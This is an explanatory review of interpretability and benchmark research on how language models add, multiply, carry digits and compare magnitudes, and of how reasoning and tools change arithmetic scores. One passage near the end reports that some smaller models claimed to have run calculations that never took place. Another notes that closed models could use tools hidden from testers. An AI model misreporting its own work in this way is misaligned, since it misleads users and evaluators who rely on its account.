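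The problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong matched more heuristic neurons on average than those it got right, although the researchers had expected models to fail when too few heuristics applied. On the problems it got wrong, the neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total. A method like this can therefore fail on one problem and succeed on a similar one, with no clear boundary between them.

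The heuristics and the helix are largely compatible. A neuron that responds to even results carries the same information as a wave with a period of two, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that they could model GPT-J's important neurons as combinations of waves. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features, but think they are only part of a more complex mechanism. Much of the disagreement is about whether a collection of heuristics counts as an algorithm. The categories of heuristic also affect the result, because the researchers chose them by looking for patterns that people can recognise.

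The same neurons seem to handle arithmetic in different formats. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems, and found a shared core of neurons. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. But the activations came from the second half of the network, where a probe can already read the answer, so the copying may have supplied the answer. The result therefore does not show that the failed attempt was close to calculating it.

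### Two paths to 95

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out 36 + 59. They found two main paths. One combined the approximate sizes of the numbers and produced a signal for a sum near 92. The other used the final digits, 6 and 9, and a stored fact to produce a signal for a sum ending in 5. Together, these signals led to 95.

Suppose the rough path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97 and the last-digit path gives a 5. The answer is then 95, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the rough path instead gave a range of 98 to 107, the same last digit would produce 105, an error of exactly ten. This resembles what happened when Zhou and colleagues removed the slow waves from GPT-2-XL's MLPs. If the rough path were right but the last-digit path gave a 4, the answer would be 94, which resembles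 what happened when they removed the fast waves from the model's attention.

Children also memorise that 6 + 9 makes 15, but in column addition they carry the 1 as a separate step. The two-path method has no such step because the rough estimate already includes the carry.

The model also used its stored fact about 6 and 9 in problems that were not written as sums. The same internal feature became active when the model predicted the end time of an astronomical observation, and when it predicted the year of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering began after 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model was adding. A model can therefore apply a memorised fact about digits to problems that look very different from the ones in which it learned that fact.

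When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. They found no sign of that procedure in the activations. The model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and separately developed its own way of adding during training. A model's correct description of carrying is therefore poor evidence that it uses that method.

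### Carrying as a matter of degree

The rough-size and last-digit paths work for numbers that fit in one token. With ten-digit numbers, a model has to write the answer over several tokens, and most of the digits depend on a carry from the right. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined how Qwen3-4B handles these carries when it adds three ten-digit numbers. The model has 4 billion parameters and uses one token per digit.

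They describe the carry into a column with a quantity they call the carry potential:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The true carry is Φ rounded down to a whole number. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units to 11. The potential Φ at the hundreds column is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, so the carry is 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, so the first digit of the answer is 5 + 1 = 6, and the full answer is 651.

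Wen and colleagues propose that the model represents something like 1.51, with some random noise, and then rounds it down. If the potential is close to a whole number, a little noise can push it across the boundary and change the carry by one. With noise of standard deviation σ, they give the chance of this as:

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

Here δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, and Q(z) is the chance that a normally distributed value lies more than z standard deviations above its mean. For Qwen3-4B, the best-fitting σ was about 0.05. With that σ, a potential of 1.51 almost never leads to an error. The chance of an error is about 2% at 1.90, 21% at 1.96, and 50% at exactly 2.

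The formula explained about 80% of the variation in the rate of off-by-one errors, which made up 93% of all errors at the digit position the researchers studied most closely. The formula also fitted Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B fairly well. In Qwen3-4B, the estimated noise rose from 0.05 with three numbers to 0.12 with four and 0.25 with five. At a noise level of 0.25, even a potential of 1.5, which is as far as possible from a boundary, would lead to an error about 5% of the time. The formula may also explain why models have trouble with close carries when they add two numbers. If the next column adds up to 9 or 10, it contributes 0.9 or 1.0 to the potential, which puts the potential near the boundary at 1.

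Wen and colleagues also pushed the model's final activation vector along the direction that separates a carry of 1 from a carry of 2. In two examples near the boundary, pushes of about 0.1 and 0.3 were enough to correct a wrong digit, while two examples further away needed pushes of about 0.5 to change. This order is what the account predicts, though there were only four examples.

In a further test, the researchers used probes to read the column sum and the carry potential, calculated the digit from these, and got 86.7% of digits right. Supplying the true carry raised the figure to 96.0%, while supplying the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%. The model's main weakness was therefore the carry, and it usually added the digits within a column correctly. Most of these measurements come from the last layer, so they describe the information the model ends up with and not the steps that produced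 it.

Small models trained only on arithmetic can develop a more distinct carry. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small model to add six-digit numbers accurately and worked out the algorithm it had learned. They then copied its weights into a larger model and trained the larger model mostly on subtraction. It reused the addition mechanism for both operations. Wen and colleagues examined specialised addition models from this line of work and found that an incompletely trained one blurred neighbouring digits together, as Qwen3-4B did, while a fully trained one kept them apart.

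*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small multiplication model that wrote a space before each digit of its answer and used the space to represent the incoming carry. The paper argues that large general-purpose models lack such a representation because their training data never required them to learn one.

### Why multiplication is different

Multiplication also involves carrying, so noise near a boundary might explain its errors too. Bolton and colleagues tested this on two-digit multiplications by Qwen3.5-2B. The best version of Wen and colleagues' formula predicted the error rates less accurately than always predicting the average. Errors did not cluster near whole-number values of the carry potential.

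One likely reason is the size of the carries. When a model adds three numbers, the potential always stays below 3. In 99 × 99, it reaches 17 and depends on several products that the model must also compute. An error in any of these products can make the digit wrong, even when the potential is far from a boundary.

Yet the model's wrong answers were close to the right ones, and its wrong tens digits usually had the correct parity. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks whether a digit is odd or even more reliably than the digit itself. This would fit the idea that the model stores different properties of a number in separate waves.

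But they examined only the answers, so they could not check whether such waves caused the pattern. The pattern also does not go with better multiplication. When the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 69.5% of the time, against 92.7% for Qwen3.5-2B. Yet the smaller model got more problems right overall, 60.8% against 56.4%.

### When a model memorises a wrong sum

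A model can produce a correct answer from memory or by calculation, but it can consistently give an arbitrary wrong answer only by memorising it. Du, Mondorf and colleagues used this difference in *Reason to Rote* (2025) to separate memorisation from calculation. They trained a four-layer model on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers. In 5% of the examples, they replaced the answer with a random number that was wrong in every digit, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 instead of 5485.

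The model first learned to add. After 4,000 training steps, it gave the correct answer to almost all of the corrupted sums, even though it had seen only wrong answers to them. From about step 5,000, it began to memorise the wrong answers. By the end, it reproduced nearly all of them and still added new pairs of numbers almost perfectly.

The model still partly calculated the true sum before overriding it with the memorised answer. Du and colleagues applied the logit lens to the first digit of the answers to the corrupted sums. At the second-to-last stage they examined, it gave the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorised wrong digit about 10% of the time, which is close to chance. At the final stage, it gave the correct digit about 0% of the time and the memorised one about 100%.

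The change took place in neurons that the model also used for ordinary addition. One neuron normally responded to sums between 7,000 and 9,000, among others. For 3536 + 4028 (7564), its activation fell from 2.07 before memorisation to 0.18 afterwards, which helped the model give the wrong answer it had memorised, 6108. The neuron's response to other sums stayed much the same. Du and colleagues call such exceptions "outlier heuristics". When they restored the neurons' earlier activations, the model lost much of its ability to reproduce the wrong answers but still answered new sums correctly.

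So a model can have a general method and still answer a particular sum from memory. The experiment depends on the memorised answer being wrong. If it were correct, recall and calculation would give the same digits and be much harder to tell apart.

### How far the choice between memory and rule breaks down

The evidence for these accounts comes mostly from small models and, except for the work on carries, from short numbers:

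| Account | Models examined | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier features (Zhou and colleagues) | Mainly GPT-2-XL, 1.5 billion parameters | Up to 260 |
| Helix (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | Three models of 6 to 8 billion | 0 to 99 |
| Bag of heuristics (Nikankin and colleagues) | Four models of 6 to 70 billion | Up to about 1,000 |
| Two paths (Anthropic) | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size not public | Two digits |
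| Carry potential (Wen and colleagues) | Three models of 4 to 8 billion | 10 to 12 digits |
| Odd-even pattern in multiplication (Bolton and colleagues) | Five models of about 1 to 3 billion | One to four digits |
| Memorised wrong sums (Du and colleagues) | A model with four layers | Four digits |

The findings about carries, odd and even digits, and memorised wrong sums therefore come only from small models. None of the studies looked inside a leading model of 2026, which may work differently.

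In the models that researchers have examined, memorisation is hard to separate from following a rule because the models have memorised the parts of the method. Some parts help with many more problems than others. A stored answer to 36 + 59 helps with one sum, while the fact that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5 helps with 200 of the 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and a cue that the result is even helps with half of them. A model with enough of these widely useful parts can add two-digit numbers it has never seen together.

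However, such parts may not help with longer numbers. A neuron that promotes results between 150 and 180 has no obvious use in a ten-digit sum, where the model also has to line up the columns and carry between them. A model can therefore generalise well to new pairs of short numbers and still fail on longer ones.

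## What do written reasoning and calculators change about a score?

Most of the methods researchers have found inside models produce an answer before the model writes any steps. Suppose a model has to give the product of 347 × 682 without written steps, and its tokens hold three digits each. It must produce 236 in one pass through its layers and 654 in the next. If it can write out its reasoning, it can first work out 347 × 600 = 208,200, 347 × 80 = 27,760 and 347 × 2 = 694, then add the results. Each token it writes takes another pass, and later passes can use the earlier results. With a calculator, the model only has to enter the numbers and copy 236,654.

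A direct answer tests what the network can work out in one or a few passes, while written reasoning tests whether it can carry out a procedure. If the model has a calculator, a bare multiplication problem tests almost nothing.

### Eight models with and without reasoning

Kreitner and colleagues gave their nine tasks to eight leading models of 2025, all since superseded. If a model's reasoning setting was adjustable, they tested it at the lowest and highest levels.

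Even with little or no reasoning, every model scored at least 95% on two comparison tasks, sorting a list of up to five numbers and picking out the largest or smallest. A third task, placing a number in the right interval, was harder for some models, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 76.0%. With reasoning, every model scored at least 99% on all three tasks.

Calculation depended much more on reasoning. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers for four of the models:

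| Model and reasoning setting | Addition | Multiplication | Division | Tokens per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, lowest | 76.6% | 14.2% | 6.6% | 21 |
| GPT-5, highest | 98.4% | 97.8% | 91.4% | 8,749 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, lowest | 82.2% | 20.6% | 21.8% | 101 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, highest | 91.0% | 42.2% | 48.0% | 11,901 |
| DeepSeek v3.1, none | 74.6% | 20.2% | 16.4% | 12 |
| DeepSeek v3.1, highest | 92.4% | 63.6% | 54.0% | 6,921 |
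| GPT OSS 120B, highest | 89.4% | 87.2% | 45.4% | 1,820 |

At the lowest settings, no model got even a quarter of the multiplications or divisions right. Kreitner and colleagues say a single calculation with reasoning takes 5,000 to 30,000 tokens. GPT-5 averaged 28,086 tokens per exponentiation but got only 46.8% right. GPT OSS 120B used far fewer tokens, about 1,800 to 3,100 for each of the harder calculations.

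The models used many tokens partly because the numbers in these problems were long. A typical pair had about 18 significant digits in total, so multiplying them on paper could take around 80 single-digit products. But writing more did not guarantee a better result. Gemini 2.5 Pro used more tokens per multiplication than GPT-5 and got fewer than half as many right.

### More thinking, and a different answer about length

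Ni tested Google's Gemini 3 on *Number Cookbook* at two thinking levels:

| Thinking level | Exact match, in-domain | Exact match, out-of-domain | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 92.5% | 63.4% | 293 |
| High | 86.4% | 85.0% | 6,247 |

With minimal thinking, Gemini 3's accuracy was 29 percentage points lower on the longer, out-of-domain numbers, but with high thinking it was only 1.4 points lower. Two testers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about how well the model generalises to longer numbers, and each would be right about the thinking level they tested.

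The out-of-domain improvement came mostly from tasks that require a procedure, such as arithmetic. Accuracy on these rose by 28.7 points, compared with 9.3 points on tasks such as comparison and conversion between notations. This fits Ni's view that written steps let the model record carries and intermediate results but can't change how the tokenizer splits the numbers.

The in-domain score fell by about 6 points. Ni attributes the drop to overthinking, where extra steps introduce mistakes into easy problems, but doesn't break down the errors, so other causes are possible. On the arithmetic questions in NumericBench, extra thinking made almost no difference (77.0% against 77.2%). Those questions use fairly short numbers, and several thousand tokens should be enough to work them out. The remaining errors may have come from something else, such as the rounding rule.

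The high thinking setting used about 21 times as many tokens in total as the minimal setting, or about 36 times as many excluding the prompt of about 125 tokens. Even at the minimal setting, Gemini 3 probably wrote out some of its working in the reply rather than answering directly. Its replies averaged 169 visible tokens at that setting, compared with 38 at the high setting, where it had done its thinking beforehand.

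### Asking for a direct answer may not produce one

Testers who want a direct answer often leave the model free to reason in writing. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found this in 16 of 20 published comparisons that used direct answers as a baseline. They compared "requested" answers, where the prompt asks for the answer alone, with "forced" ones. For forced answers, they wrote the start of the reply so that the model had to give its answer next, and stopped it after 16 tokens.

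Researchers tested 29 openly available models on school word problems, competition mathematics, and tasks in logic and language. Even when told never to show any working, the models gave answers longer than 16 tokens a third of the time. Some of these long answers only restated the question, but in the main experiment 63% of the long answers to school problems contained a step of reasoning.

The measured gain from written reasoning can depend greatly on whether the model is only asked to answer directly or is forced to. With its reasoning mode switched off, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max still wrote long answers to 79% of 398 competition problems. Telling it to reason step by step raised its accuracy by 2.7 points compared with when it was asked for direct answers, but 16.0 points compared with when it was forced to give them. Someone who saw only the first comparison might conclude that the model hardly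 needs written steps.

Solved examples in the prompt can also accidentally change whether a model writes out its reasoning. When Ariel and colleagues put five solved school problems before the question, with answers but no working, the share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. Accuracy fell by 5.7 points for requested answers and rose by 2.9 points for forced answers. The examples seemed to harm requested answers largely because they stopped the models from reasoning.

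The lowest settings in Kreitner and colleagues' tests also relied on requests. At those settings, most models averaged 11 to 22 tokens per multiplication, about enough for the answer and its formatting. Kimi K2 averaged 78, so it probably wrote out working for some problems. It also had the highest multiplication score at those settings, 23.2%.

Forcing an answer has drawbacks too, because starting a model's reply can change how it answers. Ariel and colleagues conclude that neither method suits every purpose. Asking for a short answer is better for testing how a model will perform when users do the same, while forcing the answer is better for finding out what it can do without written steps.

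### When the answer is copied from the working

A model's answer may depend on very little of the reasoning it writes out, even when the written steps appear to show how it reached that answer. *The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) tested this in three small models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B) on the first 500 problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems.

Liu took the working that each model had written for problems it got right and changed some of the numbers. The model then received the altered working as the start of its own reply and had to write only the final answer. For 3 boxes of 12 pens with 5 pens missing, the original working might be 3 × 12 = 36, then 36 − 5 = 31. Liu could change the 36, the 31 or both. The table shows how often the models still gave the right answer, on slightly different sets of problems in each row:

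| Working given to the model | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |
| Wrong intermediate numbers, right final number | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| All numbers wrong | 7.9% | 11.7% | 3.7% |
| Right intermediate numbers, wrong final number | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Right intermediate numbers, cut off before the final number | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |

Wrong intermediate numbers made almost no difference as long as the right answer was still there. In a separate test, Liu added a wrong number after otherwise correct working, and Qwen and Llama copied it 87% to 95% of the time. Gemma copied it only 12% to 19% of the time, on the subset of problems where the method worked for that model. Wording mattered as well as position. When the last number stood alone, without a phrase such as "the answer is", Qwen copied it 45% of the time and Llama 26%.

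Copying the last result is sensible if the working is right, and people do the same. When the models wrote freely, their final answer matched the last number in their working about 96% to 97% of the time, as it would if they had calculated the answer in the working and then reported it. Liu's experiments test only this last step, so they don't show whether the earlier steps involved real calculation. They do show that copying can replace calculation. Qwen could finish 39.9% of the problems when the working stopped early, but got only 7.6% right when the working included a wrong number it could copy.

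Larger models copied the wrong number less often. Qwen2.5-7B did so 9.5% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B between 4.5% and 31.7%, depending on the kind of number. Liu did not test any leading model. Still, a tester who wants to give credit for method has to check that changing a step in the written reasoning changes the answer.

### What remains to be tested when code does the sum

A model with a calculator can still choose the wrong formula or enter the wrong values. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,100 patient notes and 55 medical calculations, such as estimates of kidney function. It compares a model's own arithmetic with short programs that the model wrote and a computer ran.

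When the researchers supplied the formula and the patient's values, Qwen2.5-32B got 83.5% of the cases right by its own arithmetic and 90.5% with code. When it had to remember the formula and find the values in the note, its score with code fell to 44.7%. Models sometimes used the wrong measurement, such as heart rate in place of breathing rate, and the program then did correct arithmetic on the wrong value.

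The researchers withheld the formula and the values together, so the fall does not show which mattered more. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026), an audit of the benchmark behind these cases, reports that supplying the formula almost eliminated recall errors. The remaining errors were mainly in picking out values and in arithmetic precision.

Using code also requires the model to write a program that runs. Mistral-7B got 39.1% of the medical cases right by its own arithmetic and only 31.4% with code. Qwen2.5-7B scored about 3 points higher with code, a difference that could be due to chance.

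Stronger models may gain little accuracy from code on problems of moderate length. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 436 textbook problems in atmospheric science. For models able to program, accuracy with code was within about 3 points of accuracy with written reasoning, though written reasoning used about 1.5 times as many tokens. The marking accepted any answer within 5% of the right one, so it would have missed many of the small arithmetic errors that code prevents. Code helped more clearly on problems that needed repeated substitution until the result settled, where models answering in prose often stopped after one round.

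Tools make a larger difference when a procedure is long and a single mistake ruins the result. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested models on puzzles that required keeping track of many rearrangements, and found accuracies of 17% to 42% with written reasoning and 76% to 94% with tools. These weren't number tasks, but long multiplication requires similar tracking. The model still has to use the tool properly, which Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally failed to do in the long additions set by Bie and colleagues.

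### Crutches or ordinary equipment?

Kreitner and colleagues call reasoning chains and tools "merely crutches". They argue that a model that has to write thousands of tokens for one multiplication can't get far with a technical problem that needs hundreds of multiplications. Calling a tool takes time and can introduce errors, and the model can't use the result within a single pass.

Their experiments with BitTokens support part of this argument. They trained a small model of 117 million parameters that receives and writes each number as a single token made of binary digits. It got 97.8% of multiplications exactly right with no written steps, compared with 29.0% for the same kind of model with ordinary three-digit tokens. The test problems were new but came from the same range as the training problems. So poor direct multiplication is avoidable in such networks and depends partly on how they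 receive numbers.

The same experiments also show that extra steps can themselves help a model. In models trained on one task at a time, BitTokens did much worse than three-digit tokens at finding the mean of a list, with a log-sMAPE of 0.534 against 0.976. Kreitner and colleagues suggest that a model which writes an answer over several tokens can use the extra passes to work it out gradually, while a BitTokens model has to work it out in one pass.

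The opposing view is that direct-answer tests impose an artificial limit. Few adults could work out 347 × 682 instantly, but nobody would say that a person who needs paper for it can't multiply, or that an engineer who uses a calculator is cheating. Ni recommends tools as the default for calculations in finance, engineering and medicine, where users need the right number and it doesn't matter to them whether the network produced it unaided.

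Direct-answer tests also leave out much of the recent progress. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) attributes most of the capability gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning. According to a summary by the podcast *LessWrong (Curated & Popular)* (2026), models such as GPT-5.5 could still answer about half of the questions that take people about three minutes without written reasoning. The study covered 43 benchmarks in many fields, so this is not a measure of arithmetic.

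The second view is the better guide to what a user can get from a model, and a test of that should allow whatever the user would have. But the comparison with people is imperfect. A person who mistypes a number into a calculator may notice that the result is far too large, because they have a rough idea of the answer. A score earned with a calculator doesn't show whether a model would detect such an error. Direct answers, marked by how close they are, come nearer to testing that. They also show what a model can do with numbers in the text it reads or writes, without a separate calculation.

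### What a report has to disclose

"GPT-5 gets 97.8% of multiplications right" and "GPT-5 gets 14.2% of multiplications right" are both accurate reports of the same benchmark. To make such a score readable, a report should state:

- the model version, the test date, the reasoning setting and the token limit, with the average number of tokens generated and the share of answers that the limit cut off
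- how the tester obtained any direct answers, by request or by force, and how many were longer than an answer needs to be
- whether the prompt included solved examples, a formula or the values to use
- which tools the model could use, how often it used them, and who ran the code.

The last item is hard to establish for closed models because they run on their developers' computers. Kreitner and colleagues told the models in capital letters not to use calculators or Python, and the visible reasoning was consistent with the models following that instruction. Because hidden tool use was still possible, they advise treating closed models' scores as an upper bound. This matters most for high scores. GPT-5 is very unlikely to have had a working calculator when it got 14.2% of multiplications right. When it got 97.8% right, it produced thousands of tokens of reasoning, which suggests but doesn't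 prove that it worked the problems out itself.

A model's own account of its tool use isn't conclusive either. Ran and colleagues found that, in rare cases, some smaller models claimed to have run calculations that never took place. Testers can avoid this problem by running the code themselves and keeping a record. They can also run openly available models on their own computers with no tools attached. Several current flagship models present a further difficulty: according to Ariel and colleagues, their developers no longer let users switch reasoning off.

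## Do models have a sense of magnitude apart from exact calculation?

When GPT-5 had to multiply without reasoning, most of its answers were wrong, but they were usually close to the right value. Researchers have asked whether language models have a sense of magnitude, meaning a rough idea of how large a number is without calculating it exactly. In people, one sign of this sense is that two numbers are harder to compare when they are closer together. To look for the same pattern in models, researchers ask them which of two numbers is larger. They also give models calculations that can be solved with a rough estimate or a shortcut.

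### Why 9.11 looked larger than 9.9

Many leading models of 2024 answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Ni attributes this to tokenizers, which often split the numbers into 9, ., 11 and 9, ., 9. A model that compares the last tokens as whole numbers will rank 9.11 higher because 11 is more than 9. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an example of the same mistake in written reasoning. Comparing 9.11 with 9.8, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, wrote that the whole-number parts were equal and that .11 was greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8.

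Tokens can't be the whole explanation, because the same model can get the same numbers right or wrong depending on the prompt. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B could tell which of 9.8 and 9.11 was bigger. The model was always wrong when the prompt labelled the question "Q:" and the answer "A:", and always right when a plain question ended with "Answer:". It compared 8.7 with 8.12 correctly in both formats, although those numbers have the same form as 9.8 and 9.11. The study covered only five pairs of numbers. Sandoval ran each prompt 1,000 times, but the model was set to pick the most likely token, so the repeats add little. The way particular numbers are commonly used may also matter, since version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.9, but Sandoval did not test this.

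### Designs that block digit reading

A model can compare two whole numbers by checking which has more digits. If the lengths are equal, it can compare the first digits from the left that differ. For 48,120 and 47,990, those are the second digits, and 8 is more than 7. This method works at any length and requires only the order of the ten digits, so a perfect score is weak evidence that a model has a sense of the numbers' size. The method fails on decimals if the model counts digits after the point, because it would then judge 9.11 to be larger than 9.9.

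Writing the two numbers in different notations is one way to block this method. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, since superseded, got 94.2% right without extended reasoning. Seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 50.0% and 70.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Yet models could compare numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy.

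Probes trained on the seven open models' internal states identified the larger number 93.5% to 98.9% of the time. Yuchi and colleagues conclude that the models encode more information about numbers than they can express. But comparing the probes with the models' own answers favours the probes, which were trained on such pairs, while the models were given one solved example. When the researchers trained the models on the task, their average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 91.6%. This suggests that the models had the information, but most needed training to use it in their answers.

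A second set of probes estimated the size of each number. For Mistral 7B, the typical error was about 2.3% on simple test prompts and 19% on numbers in scientific papers. Across the models, these estimates were too rough to rank two numbers that differed by less than about 15%.

Even when the numbers are in mixed formats, a model can convert 5.7 × 10² exactly into 570 and then compare digits. Testers therefore also control the ratio between the numbers and look at which pairs cause mistakes. The ratio has to vary separately from the difference. For example, 10 and 20 differ by 10, as do 100 and 110, but the ratios are 2 and 1.1.

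Single digits are poorly suited to telling whether models respond to the difference between two numbers or to their ratio. *A Neural Model of Number Comparison with Surprisingly Robust Generalization* (2022) calculated a correlation of −0.84 between the difference and the ratio of the smaller number to the larger, across all pairs from 1 to 9. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) studied the internal vectors for these digits in four models and found that the similarity between vectors closely followed both the difference and the ratio. Given the correlation, this is closer to one finding than two.

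### The Weber's-law study

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) combined mixed formats with controlled ratios. Weber's law holds that the smallest difference a person can notice is a constant fraction of the starting magnitude, called the Weber fraction. With a fraction of 0.20, someone who can only just tell 10 from 12 can only just tell 100 from 120.

Cacioli registered the hypotheses and the criteria for success before collecting data. The main models were Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and Cacioli added Qwen2.5 7B later. All three are small and out of date.

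The first test measured distances between the models' internal vectors for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. If a model spaced numbers evenly, 100 and 200 would be ten times as far apart as 10 and 20. On a logarithmic scale, the two gaps would be equal, because the larger number in each pair is twice the smaller. Cacioli made the same measurements for lengths of time from a second to a year and for distances from a metre to 1,000 kilometres.

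Logarithmic spacing fitted better than even spacing in all 96 combinations of two models, three kinds of quantity and 16 layers. In the layers where it fitted Llama's numbers best, it explained 83% to 88% of the variation, while even spacing explained 14% to 32%. For lengths of time, a slightly different compressed curve fitted better than a logarithm in nine of Llama's 16 layers and four of Mistral's. The method can't distinguish a logarithm from other smooth curves that place large numbers closer together.

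The second test asked which of two expressions was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". It used 1,500 pairs with ratios from 1.05 to 3. The table also includes a control with ordinary numerals:

| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed formats | 78.5% | 74.8% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy followed the ratio | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weber fraction | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.04 to 0.36 | Not reported | 0.04 to 1.53 |
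| Ordinary numerals | 99.9% | 50.0% | 99.9% |
| Lengths of time | 47.9% | 47.1% | Not tested |
| Distances | 49.7% | 50.0% | Not tested |

Llama's Weber fraction of 0.20 is within the 0.10 to 0.25 range that Cacioli cites for people, though its confidence interval extends well beyond that range on both sides. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference between numbers than on their ratio, so its figure of 0.53 doesn't have the usual meaning of a Weber fraction. The hypothesis failed because Cacioli had required both main models to follow Weber's law.

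Llama's accuracy also changed less with the ratio than a person's would. In a standard model of the approximate number system, each magnitude carries random noise in proportion to its size. If r is the ratio of the larger number to the smaller and w is the Weber fraction, then:

P(correct) = Φ((r − 1) / (w × √(1 + r²)))

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a normally distributed value falls below a point z standard deviations above its mean. With w = 0.20, the formula predicts 57% accuracy at a ratio of 1.05 and 99.9% at a ratio of 3. Llama scored 75.2% and 89.2%, which is better than the noise should allow on the closest pairs and worse than predicted at a ratio of 3. A likely explanation is that it converted many of the expressions exactly and misread others whatever the ratio. Cacioli corrected the Weber fraction for a bias toward one answer position. Such a bias could cause mistakes on easy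 pairs but would not normally raise accuracy on hard ones.

Mistral scored 50.0% on ordinary numerals because it favoured one answer position. The prompt probably caused this, because both main models got at least 97.6% right on ordinary numerals in a later test.

Llama and Mistral also scored at chance on durations and distances, even though their internal spacing for these was logarithmic too. But the questions mixed units, such as one year against 200 days, so a model that couldn't convert units would fail even if it had a good sense of magnitude. Cacioli had planned a single-unit version in case this was a problem, but did not run it.

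The causal test checked whether the models use their internal scale when they compare numbers. Cacioli found a direction in the activations that tracked the logarithm of a number, pushed the activations along it, and measured how much the model's choice changed. The registered version used ordinary numerals and failed, partly because the models compared numerals so reliably that a push could hardly change the answer.

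In a more informative follow-up with mixed formats, pushes in layer 5 of Llama shifted the probability of an answer by an average of 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as pushes in random directions. In layer 23, where the spacing was closest to logarithmic, the effect was only 1.2 times as large as for random directions. Cacioli therefore could not show that the scale mattered in the layer where it was clearest. In Mistral, the contrast between layers was smaller, with ratios of 2.9 and 2.3.

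The direction is uncertain. Cacioli derived it from only 26 numbers, each represented by a vector of 4,096 values, so many directions would have fitted the data perfectly. The later layers could also use magnitude in a way that shifting the vectors along one direction doesn't reveal.

### One scale, separate digits or strings?

Researchers disagree about how models encode magnitude. Cacioli reports that AlQuabeh and colleagues found logarithmic spacing, while Zhu and colleagues concluded that the encoding was linear because simple probes could recover numbers' values. Cacioli argues that both findings can be right, since a logarithmic scale is almost linear over a short range. For example, the step from 109 to 110 on a logarithmic scale is only about 8% shorter than the step from 100 to 101.

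Levy and Geva (2024) argue in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that the models they studied encode each digit separately. They note that Zhu and colleagues' probes gave values that correlated with the right ones but were seldom exact, so those results can't explain how models do exact arithmetic. Levy and Geva trained a separate probe for each digit of numbers up to 2,000, reading the digit as a position on a circle with ten steps. The probes recovered every digit of a new number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. A single probe for the whole number succeeded less than 1% of the time.

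The digit code also affected what Llama wrote. When Levy and Geva changed one digit by five inside the model, for example to turn 375 into 325, the output changed exactly as intended in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. A similar change based on a linear scale worked less than 1% of the time. Levy and Geva acknowledge that the model may also encode numbers in other ways, since the rate of exact changes was low.

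Llama's errors also suggest that it represents digits separately rather than placing the whole number on a single scale. When it added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If the right answer is 833, noise on a single scale should produce answers such as 831 or 834, while a mistake in one digit could produce 823 or 633. Levy and Geva suggest that storing digits separately makes a number more robust to small errors. A 1% error turns 120 into 121 on a single scale, but is too small to change a digit stored on its own.

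Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, found that models also treat numbers partly as strings of characters. They asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999, then compared the ratings with logarithmic distance and edit distance. Edit distance is the number of characters that must change to turn one string into another, so 100 and 200 are one step apart. Logarithmic distance alone explained about 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone about 21%, and the two together about 73%.

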